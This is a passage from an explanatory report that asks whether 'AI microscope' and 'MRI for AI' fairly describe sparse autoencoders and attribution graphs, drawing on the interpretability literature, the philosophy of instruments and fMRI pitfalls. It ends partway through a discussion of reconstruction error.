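# "AI microscope" and "MRI for AI": how well the comparisons fit sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

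## The two phrases and the tools they describe

AI developers use the comparisons "AI microscope" and "MRI for AI" for tools for looking inside language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train these models on large amounts of text instead of writing rules for how to answer questions. Training produces billions of numbers that together generate the answers, but even the developers cannot tell why from reading the numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out the reasons, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the individual internal steps. The comparisons mostly describe two of its tools, the sparse autoencoder and the attribution graph.

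The developers who coined the phrases "AI microscope" and "MRI for AI" claimed much less than the phrases suggest, at least in the fuller versions of what they wrote. People commonly think of a microscope or a scanner as recording what is there, so the comparison can lead readers to assume that the AI tools produce a neutral and complete record. The units and boundaries of a neutral record would not depend on the choices of whoever built or set the instrument, and a complete record would leave out nothing relevant to the question.

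### Where the phrases come from

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Anthropic blog post of March 27, 2025, describes an attempt, inspired by neuroscience, to build "a kind of AI microscope" that would identify patterns of activity and flows of information. The post mostly summarizes findings from the two technical papers it accompanied. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and found the concept "rabbit" active before the model began the second line. When they subtracted that concept, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead.

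In the same post, Anthropic described three limits of the method. It captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. Some of the mechanisms it shows may be artifacts of the tool rather than part of the model. A person also needs a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of only tens of words. The first two limits bear directly on completeness and neutrality, and the third is practical.

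In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took the microscope comparison further than the other paper did, and with more caveats. "Like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see," they wrote. They got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published cases from those successes. Even in those cases, they said, the findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the diagrams are simplifications that the researchers made by subjective judgment. They also compared the units their tool finds to the cells that early microscopists saw, but warned against taking this literally, because a cell is well defined and their own unit is still "fuzzy". They defended the comparison on the grounds of usefulness rather than neutrality or completeness, arguing that a microscope proves its worth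 by the discoveries it makes possible and that interpretability tools should be judged the same way.

The MRI comparison comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the field had spent years trying to create the analogue of a precise and accurate MRI that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". "Fully reveal" is a claim of completeness that goes further than anything in the microscope post, but it describes a goal. Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, a true "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He considered existing practice too "nascent and undeveloped" for a law to require it. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model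 might hold a billion or more, which would put the share found at about three percent at best.

Elsewhere in the essay, though, Amodei wrote of "the MRI of interpretability" as something that already helps researchers intervene in models. His example was a version of Claude in which Anthropic had amplified the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Someone who read only that passage could reasonably conclude that such an MRI already exists.

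### How other laboratories and the press use them

Google DeepMind compared its tools to a microscope eight months before Anthropic's post. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, says researchers use them "as a kind of 'microscope'" to see inside a language model. The laboratory put "microscope" in quotation marks there, but the company's other descriptions omit them. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, written for developers, describes Gemma Scope as "acting like a powerful microscope" and offering "unprecedented transparency" into the models' decisions. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemma Scope*, says sparse autoencoders "act as microscopes". Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced a much larger release for the Gemma 3 models on December 19, 2025, says the collection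 "acts as a microscope" and lets researchers see what models are "thinking about".

Journalists used both comparisons and sometimes swapped one for the other. In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, published in Fortune on the day of Anthropic's post, Kahn (2025) wrote that the new tool was "a bit like the fMRI scans" neuroscientists use to find the brain regions most involved in a task. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity, while an ordinary MRI scan shows the brain's structure. Kahn also noted that the tool is an approximation, may miss neurons that matter, and does not capture how the model shifts its attention. Shorter accounts tended to omit these caveats. Fast Company, after speaking to the Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson, described "a sort of 'AI microscope'" that observes how a model links words and concepts to reach an answer.

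Both comparisons were still in use in 2026. In January, InfoQ (2026) repeated Google's description of Gemma Scope as a microscope for its language models. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, compared Anthropic's tracing tools to the MRI scans that doctors use to study brain activity.

On December 1, 2025, less than three weeks before Gemma Scope 2 came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could attack directly. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, he wrote, it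 had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. An MRI that "fully reveals" a model would achieve the team's older aim.

"Microscope AI" is an older term than "AI microscope" and names a different idea. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 and 2020, drawing on Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. People would train a model on data they want to understand, never let it act in the world, and use interpretability to read out what it had learned about the data. An AI microscope is for studying the model itself, while microscope AI uses the model to study genomes, medical images or whatever else it was trained on. Anthropic has also noted that taking apart models built for scientific work can yield insight into the science. The question of neutrality arises indirectly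 for microscope AI too, but the two phrases in this report concern studying the model itself.

### What there is to look at

Current language models, called transformers, work on tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a special symbol. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, typically several thousand, and revises it layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

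Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers revise the activations. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, so the activation at "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws from each earlier one. MLP layers work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and produce an output that depends on it. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

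Researchers first tried to study such a model by recording what each neuron responds to, but they found neurons that respond to many unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

A two-neuron example shows how this could work. Suppose a model has to represent three concepts with two numbers, one per neuron. It can give the concepts arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The test for a concept multiplies the activation by that concept's arrow, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the test gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two. A rule that ignores negative results then recovers A perfectly. If A and B are both present,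 each scores only 0.5. If all three are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and no concept can be recovered. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts occur at once. It also makes single neurons misleading, because the first number changes with all three concepts.

Sparse autoencoders depend on a model using only a few concepts at once. Google DeepMind argued that this is likely because a model will draw on relativity for a question about Einstein and on eggs for a text about omelettes, but is unlikely to draw on relativity for a text about omelettes.

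Researchers now disagree about how common superposition is. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. The paper revisits an early image model whose last layer had looked hopelessly mixed. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, preliminary audits estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job.

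Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and a question about the fourth Gospel (John the evangelist). Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look like a clear case of polysemanticity. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

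This work is recent, and most interpretability tools still do not use neurons as their units. But it matters for the comparisons. If neurons are mostly unreadable, researchers have to do some kind of untangling before they can observe anything. If neurons are mostly readable, untangling is one option among several, and a researcher who picks it has already chosen what the units are.

### Sparse autoencoders

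A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations they have collected from the model under study. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the basic version:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + d

Here x is the activation. E is the encoder, a table of weights with one row for each entry in the new list, and b holds one adjustable offset per entry. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result, f, is the list of strengths. D is the decoder, a table with one column per entry, and each column is a direction in the same space as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and a fixed offset d to get x̂ ("x-hat"), the rebuilt activation.

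A feature is one entry of f together with its direction in D, and the whole set of directions is a sparse dictionary. A feature is by construction a unit of the SAE, but whether it is also a unit of the original model is in dispute.

Training adjusts E, b, D and d to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

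The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in x and its counterpart in x̂. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths of all n features times λ (lambda), a number that the researcher sets. Researchers also fix the length of the directions, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to match. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate.

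The penalty makes the basic SAE understate the strength of the features it finds and miss faint ones. Suppose an activation contains a single direction with a true strength of s, and the SAE assigns it a strength of a. The loss is then (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = s − λ/2. If the researcher sets λ to 0.4, a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.8, and anything weaker than 0.2 comes out as zero. Later designs reduce this problem. The SAEs of Gemma Scope replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged if it is above. Google DeepMind presented this as a better balance between detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are.

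Neither term of the loss measures meaning. After training, a person or another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and proposes a label. One Gemma Scope feature is active on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and on "socks" in "knock their socks off", so its label refers to idioms. Google DeepMind stressed in its announcement that researchers do not specify which features the SAE should find, and that it reveals structure they did not predict. This supports the microscope comparison, because a microscope should show more than its builders put into it. However, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and it is an assumption that these are the features the model itself uses. In the same announcement, Google DeepMind wrote that researchers "hope" the best way for the SAE to do its task is to find the features the model really uses.

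These tools also require large-scale training, unlike a lens that is ground once and can be pointed at anything. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer and sublayer output of two Gemma 2 models. Together the SAEs have more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Training them took about 15 percent of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters in total.

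### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a model's state at one place, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder, a related tool, approximates one step of that computation. It takes the input to an MLP layer and is trained to predict the layer's output, also using only a few active features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind Anthropic's microscope post, used a variant that spans the whole model, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. For layer number ℓ:

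a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

The residual stream at layer ℓ is x(ℓ), the encoder for that layer is E(ℓ), and a(ℓ) is the list of feature strengths there. D(1→ℓ) is the decoder that carries features from layer 1 to layer ℓ, and there is one such decoder for each layer up to ℓ itself. The sum ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's approximation of y(ℓ), the MLP's true output at that layer. As before, the loss consists of a squared error between ŷ and y, now summed over all layers, and a sparsity penalty. The penalty for a single feature is λ·tanh(c·‖D‖·a), where a is the feature's strength, ‖D‖ is the combined length of all the directions it writes to, and c, like λ, is a number the researchers choose. Because tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, a feature that is clearly on adds about the same penalty however strong it is. The total penalty is therefore roughly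 proportional to the number of active features.

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the case studies, has 30 million features, of which on the order of a hundred are active at any one token. The researchers replace the MLP layers with the CLT and examine the resulting model, which they call a replacement model. Batson acknowledged in Kahn's article that the method yields pieces "that are new, that aren't like the original neurons". This differs from optical microscopy, in which researchers usually examine the specimen itself rather than a second one built from different parts.

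An attribution graph is a diagram of how the replacement model gets from a particular prompt to a particular next token. Ameisen and colleagues first make a local replacement model, which fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original model and adds back whatever the CLT failed to rebuild, so that the output matches the original exactly. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the added corrections, called error nodes. The number on an arrow between two features is the strength of the first feature times the weight of its connection to the second, and the numbers on all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers then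 group related features by hand. In the finished diagram for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a path leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" then both lead to "Austin". Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information passed from one token to another, but not why the model moved it.

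## Whether real microscopes and MRI scanners observe neutrally and completely

Ordinary microscopes do not produce a fully neutral or complete record, so calling a tool an "AI microscope" does not imply that it produces one. Microscope images are much closer to neutral than to complete, and the same is true of MRI scans of the brain's structure. Functional MRI, which maps brain activity, falls well short of being either.

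### Two properties and an argument

An instrument is neutral if its units and boundaries do not depend on the choices of its builder or user, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the question. These properties differ from accuracy, which is how close the recorded values are to the true ones, and from resolution, which is the smallest distance at which an instrument can distinguish two things.

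A map that colours each electoral district by average income can be accurate without being neutral, because officials chose the district boundaries, and different boundaries would produce a different pattern. An accurate bathroom scale is incomplete for a doctor who wants to know how much of a patient's weight is fat. A satellite picture with poor resolution is complete if the only question is whether a lake has dried up.

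An instrument can be neutral in this sense and still observe from a particular perspective. Elgin's *Keeping Things in Perspective* explains the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that scientific evidence always comes from some perspective. A photographer who walks round a house changes which walls appear in the picture without moving the walls. Neutrality is also possible without a single correct level of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. A biologist can choose to study cells rather than organs, but that choice does not determine where a particular cell ends.

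With these definitions, the case against the two phrases can be put as an argument:

1. The phrases "AI microscope" and "MRI for AI" suggest a neutral and complete record.
2. The record that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce is incomplete.
3. The tools, and the people who train them, partly impose the units of that record.
4. Therefore the phrases mislead.

Premises 2 and 3 are about the AI tools, but premise 1 is about what the phrases suggest, and it can be defended in two ways. The phrases may suggest neutrality and completeness because microscopes and scanners really are neutral and complete. Or they may do so only because readers believe the instruments are, in which case the phrases could mislead however the instruments work.

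### What a light microscope does to a specimen

Most tissue is too thick and too transparent to study under a microscope as it is. A laboratory usually soaks it in a formaldehyde solution to stop decay, replaces the water with alcohol and the alcohol with a solvent, embeds the tissue in wax, and cuts slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. It then stains the slices, most commonly with a pair of dyes that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink.

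Much is lost when tissue is prepared for a microscope. A slice shows one plane, so a cell can appear to have no nucleus because the knife missed it. The alcohol and solvent dissolve fat, so fat cells show up as empty holes. Some omissions are useful, as with the stain that Camillo Golgi introduced in 1873. It blackens only a few percent of the neurons in a piece of brain, which let anatomists follow single neurons. If it had stained them all, they would have formed a solid black tangle.

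Light itself sets another limit. Ernst Abbe worked out in the same year that the smallest separation a microscope can resolve is about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, d is about 196 nanometres. An influenza virus is roughly half that size. Better glass does not help, although newer methods get round the limit by switching fluorescent molecules on and off.

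Preparing a sample can also create features that were not there in life. Fixing and drying, for example, shrink tissue and open gaps between cells. Using electron microscopes, biologists saw folded membranes inside bacteria, named them mesosomes and proposed functions for them. Researchers later traced the folds to the chemicals used to fix the cells, because rapidly frozen bacteria did not show them. Anthropic similarly warns that some of the mechanisms in its graphs may be artifacts of the tool.

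A microscope slide is incomplete and sometimes wrong, but the stain does not determine where a cell ends. If a technician uses a different dye, or views a living cell unstained with a phase-contrast microscope (which turns small delays in the light into differences in brightness), the outline stays in the same place. Biologists also discovered that the mesosome was an artifact by varying the preparation, because the structure disappeared when they did. The microscopist's choices largely determine what appears but have much less influence on its boundaries. Lindsey and colleagues conceded that features lack this advantage when they wrote that, unlike cells, features are not well defined.

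### Whether anyone observes through an instrument

Some philosophers doubt that a microscope lets anyone observe small things at all. According to van Fraassen's *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), observation is perception without instruments, though people can detect things with them. He suggested thinking of the microscope as an engine that produces new phenomena, which scientific theories then have to account for, rather than as a window onto a hidden level of nature. This proposal is part of his constructive empiricism, which holds that science aims at truth about what people can observe, and that someone can accept a theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Empiricism*).

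Van Fraassen mainly compared microscope images to rainbows. Two people standing apart see a rainbow in different places, so there is no coloured arch at either place. But a camera records the rainbow too, so they are not imagining it. He called such things "public hallucinations" and put reflections in water in the same class. A reflection of a tree does picture something real, and anyone can confirm this by looking at both the tree and the water and checking how the angles match. He argued that nobody can make that check for an organism too small to see, so scientists assume the geometric relation between the organism and its image instead of measuring both. He concluded that it is reasonable to withhold belief in the organism, not that the organism is unreal.

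Several philosophers objected to van Fraassen's view. Paul Teller pointed out that a person at the eyepiece seems to see the organism itself, with no image in between. Van Fraassen answered that this describes the viewer's reaction and does not settle what the viewer is looking at. When the same microscope projects onto a wall, he noted, people readily say they are seeing an image. Paul Churchland imagined beings born with an electron microscope permanently attached to the left eye. They would say they observe viruses, yet a human at an eyepiece would be in the same position. Ian Hacking appealed to the agreement between microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles. Marc Alspector-Kelly argued that looking at a tree with the naked eye also involves an assumed relation, between the tree and one's experience of it.

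Van Fraassen maintained most of his position, but wrote that he would not much mind if readers rejected his view for the optical microscope, as long as they accepted it for the electron microscope. If he is right, no instrument has the property that premise 1 attributes to microscopes. Defenders of the phrases could use this against premise 1, but it would be a weak defense, because his doubt applies equally to all unobservable things and so cannot distinguish a good instrument from a bad one.

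His test for reflections is more useful here, because researchers can apply it to part of what the AI tools do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that researchers can read every number in a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene wherever they like, but that they must posit features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Researchers can therefore compare an SAE's rebuilt activation with the real one, number by number, as one compares a reflection with a tree. They can't compare a feature with the model's own unit this way, because nobody has an independent view of what the model's units are, or whether it has any.

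This is also where the microscope comparison fits least well. A microscope shows things too small for the eye to see. In a language model, researchers can read every weight and activation exactly before they train an SAE, and the difficulty is knowing how to group these values.

### How a scanner computes a picture of the brain's structure

An MRI scanner makes images without a lens, mainly from radio signals given off by hydrogen nuclei. Hydrogen is plentiful in the body's water and fat, and its nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In the scanner's strong field, slightly more of them line up with the field than against it. A radio pulse tips them out of line, and they give off a faint signal as they swing around the direction of the field like tilted spinning tops. The signal's frequency is proportional to the field's strength, at about 42.6 million cycles per second for each tesla, or about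 64 million in a common 1.5-tesla scanner.

The antenna picks up signals from a whole slice of the head at once. To separate them by location, the scanner uses extra coils that make the field slightly stronger on one side, so that the nuclei there turn slightly faster. Suppose there were only two places in the head, with signals of 5 and 3. When both turn in step, the antenna receives the sum, 8. The scanner then switches on the extra coils just long enough to put the second place half a turn ahead, so that its signal counts as negative, and the antenna receives 2. The computer recovers the 5 as half the sum of 8 and 2, and the 3 as half their difference. A real scan collects tens of thousands of such combinations per slice, and the computer solves for all the places together with a calculation called a Fourier transform.

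A structural MRI scan is therefore a computed image, but the computation reverses a well-understood physical process and needs no theory of what the brain is doing. The operator's choice of pulse timing still affects whether the fluid in the brain's cavities looks dark or bright. Damage that is invisible at one setting can be obvious at another, so radiologists usually order scans at several settings. As with stains, though, the edges of the cavities appear in the same place at every setting.

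An MRI image is made up of voxels, small boxes that are often about a millimetre across and whose size depends on the scanner's settings. The dependence on settings does little harm, because nobody mistakes a voxel for a part of the brain. But the scan is incomplete, because a cubic millimetre of the brain's outer layer contains tens of thousands of neurons and the scan gives one number for all of them. Dense bone gives almost no signal, and a patient who moves can create patterns in the image that are not in the head.

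### How functional MRI infers activity

Functional MRI uses the same kind of scanner to find which parts of the brain become more active during a task. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. Roskies (2007) explains in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* that active tissue changes the local supply of oxygen-rich blood, and that blood with and without oxygen has different magnetic properties. The resulting change in the signal lags 3 to 5 seconds behind the neural activity. It does not distinguish neurons that excite their neighbours from neurons that inhibit them, and it can come from a vein some distance from the active site.

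The signal is also faint and noisy, so researchers use a statistical model to find it. In a simple form, for each voxel,

y(t) = β·h(t) + c + e(t)

Here y(t) is the measured signal at time t. Researchers calculate h(t) in advance as the rise and fall in blood oxygen they would expect if the tissue responded to the task. The constant c is the voxel's baseline, and e(t) is the part of the signal that does not fit the model. The computer finds the β that fits best, divides it by its uncertainty, and colours the voxel if the result passes a threshold. It then usually lays the colours over a structural scan, so the familiar picture of a brain with glowing patches combines a grey image of anatomy with a coloured map of test results.

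Roskies thought it plausible, but did not test, that non-specialists see the coloured map as a photograph of brain activity. She gave several reasons why they should not. A photograph shares visible properties with its subject, such as shape and colour, while the firing of neurons has no visible appearance. People also have a good sense of what could have produced a given photograph, but with functional images even specialists do not know exactly which kinds of neural activity would lead to the same signal.

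Her most important reason is that a functional image is "belief-opaque": it does not contain the information a viewer needs to interpret it. Researchers nearly always subtract activity during a comparison task from activity during the task of interest. A study of reading might subtract activity during rest with the eyes closed, or activity while looking at meaningless strings of letters. The two comparisons would produce different maps from the same recordings of people reading, and neither map would show which comparison was used. The choice of statistical test can also change the map. A functional image is therefore not neutral by the definition given above, because the edges of a coloured patch depend partly on the researchers' choices.

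Roskies wrote that functional MRI is quite good at showing where a signal arises, within the limits of its resolution, and called it an invaluable scientific tool.

The standard way of drawing the maps also makes them incomplete. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) criticized hiding every result below the threshold. In one of their examples, the conventional picture shows a single active cluster on the right side of the brain. When they also showed the weaker results, in fainter colours, responses appeared across the brain and the two sides looked much more alike.

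### The salmon in the scanner

The best-known demonstration of how functional MRI can go wrong is *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a 1.5-tesla scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, in 12 blocks of 10 seconds separated by 12 seconds of rest. They asked the salmon to say what emotion each person was feeling. They then used the standard model to look for voxels whose signal rose while the photographs were on display, and found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of such voxels in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

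The cause was the number of tests. The analysis counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in a thousand tries. A typical functional scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 should pass that threshold by chance even with no real activity. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so an error rate of 5 percent would require each voxel to pass a threshold of about 4 in 10 million. Bennett and colleagues thought this too strict for brain scans, in which neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, and used two less severe corrections. With either correction, no voxels counted as active, even when the researchers raised the acceptable error rate from 5 to 25 percent.

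The study shows that many researchers were not using a correction that gave the right answer and was already available in every major software package. It does not prove that brain scanners show whatever one likes, though people sometimes tell the story that way. Bennett and colleagues found that 74 percent of 260 relevant articles from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage* had made a correction, compared with 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. The study does not address structural MRI. The false clusters are mainly a failure of accuracy, and they bear on neutrality only because the researcher's choice of threshold determined whether anything appeared.

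### Dead salmons in AI interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, applies the lesson to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon as a case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. A network with random weights is the natural test subject because it has learned nothing. The paper cites earlier reports of such results for many methods, including sparse autoencoders.

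The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. At every layer the probes did far better than guessing, which many researchers would have taken as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. Then they repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

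p = (1 + the number of random copies that did at least as well) / (100 + 1)

No layer showed a statistically significant difference between the trained model and the random ones. A random network still passes on a lot of information about the words it receives, and the probe can use that information even though the network is untrained.

Other results passed the test. When probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model called Pythia, the later layers of the trained model clearly outperformed those of a version with random layers but intact initial word representations. The test therefore separates what a model has learned to compute from what was already in its input.

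The paper's larger claim is that interpretability has a harder problem than the salmon study did. Correcting for multiple tests removes the salmon study's false positives, but it does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For instance, a network may contain two pathways that are each enough to produce an answer, so a researcher can build a convincing account around either. The explanation that researchers report then depends on the method and settings they happened to use, which is a lack of neutrality that greater accuracy would not remove.

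The paper's experiments cover only probes, so its claims about other methods rest on the earlier studies it cites and on its theoretical argument. The paper also points to an advantage over neuroscience. Researchers can easily scramble a network's weights as often as they like and test their methods on a network known to have no learned structure, which nobody can do with a living brain.

### Whether such pictures and words persuade people

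If scanners and microscopes are neither fully neutral nor complete, premise 1 has to rest on what readers believe about them. The closest evidence comes from experiments on brain images. McCabe and Castel (2007), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students short invented news articles that contained bad reasoning, such as the claim that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activate the same part of the brain. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. They rated the reasoning highest when the article had a brain image, although the image added nothing to the text.

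In a second experiment, with 128 students, a brain image did slightly better than an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain, but the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard on a two-sided test. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. McCabe and Castel described all three effects as small to medium.

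The finding became popular and then failed to replicate. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people. Combining their data with the original results, they estimated that a brain image raises agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found no special effect of images, and Farah said she was "reassured", according to a press release by Munoz. KNKX (2013) published a commentary on the question of why so many people had so easily believed in the power of brain images on such weak evidence. Critics of the AI phrases might ask the same about their own belief that the phrases mislead people, since it is tempting to assume that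 others are easily misled.

Words had a larger effect than pictures. Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of an experiment in which readers judged bad explanations of psychological findings, some of them padded with irrelevant neuroscience. Combined with the original study, the replications showed that the padding raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. This result is more relevant here than the one for pictures, because "AI microscope" is a phrase. But the readers rated how satisfying an explanation was, and were not asked whether they thought the science was complete or free of the researchers' choices.

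None of these experiments tested the AI phrases, so they cannot establish premise 1. In a simple, direct test, researchers could give two groups the same account of an attribution graph but call the graph an "AI microscope" for only one group. They could then ask both groups how much of the model's computation they think the graph shows and whether another team's tool would find the same parts.

### Whether a fallible instrument promises anything

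A developer can reply that comparing a tool to a microscope doesn't imply that it observes neutrally or completely, because real microscopes are limited and everyone who works with them knows it. Lindsey and colleagues made a version of this point when they wrote that their tools, like any microscope, are limited in what they can show.

The reply succeeds on completeness. An ordinary microscope slide can leave out the fat, nearly all of the depth and everything smaller than 200 nanometres, so readers who take "microscope" to imply a complete view have misunderstood microscopes. The reply does not cover Amodei's hope for an MRI that would "fully reveal" a model's workings, because the expectation of completeness there comes from his added words, not from the comparison.

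Some instruments observe more neutrally than others. Functional MRI results depend so heavily on users' choices that comparing a tool to fMRI is a very modest claim. Kahn's remark in Fortune that the new tool was a bit like fMRI is therefore the most cautious of the comparisons, at least for readers who know how fMRI works. But "MRI for AI" drops the "functional", and Amodei's description, "precise and accurate", fits an anatomical scan better. Structural scans and light microscopes miss a great deal, but the boundaries of what they show mostly stay the same when someone changes the stain or the settings.

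Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Someone who knows microscopes well would expect an AI microscope to miss things and occasionally produce artifacts, but not to show different parts when developers retrain it with different settings. If it does, the comparison misleads even well-informed readers, so premise 3 matters more to the argument than premise 2.

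## Reconstruction error and error nodes

Premise 2, that the record is incomplete, is easier to test than premise 3. Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, so they can compare them with a sparse dictionary's reconstruction and measure the difference. This reconstruction error is substantial in the published dictionaries for Claude models, and attribution graphs include it as error nodes. Its size is well documented, but researchers still disagree about what it contains.

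### Three ways to measure what is missing

For an activation x and its rebuilt version x̂, the reconstruction error is the vector

e = x − x̂

A common way to express its size is to compare squared lengths:

normalized error = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and an SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3). The error is (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1. The squared length of the activation is 3² + 4² = 25, so the normalized error is 1/25, or 4 percent. But the error is a fifth as long as the activation, so a small normalized error can correspond to a fairly long error.

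Unexplained variance divides the same squared error by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. Suppose a model produces only two activations, (3, 4) and (3, 0), equally often, and the SAE rebuilds them as (3, 3) and (3, 1). The mean is (3, 2). Each activation's squared distance from the mean is 4 and each squared error is 1, so the unexplained variance is 25 percent. The normalized error for the same pair is only 2/34, or about 6 percent, because the constant 3 adds to the activations' squared lengths but not to their distances from the mean.

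A third measure is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the original activation with the rebuilt one. The usual score is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability falls from 50 to 40 percent, cross-entropy rises by ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22.

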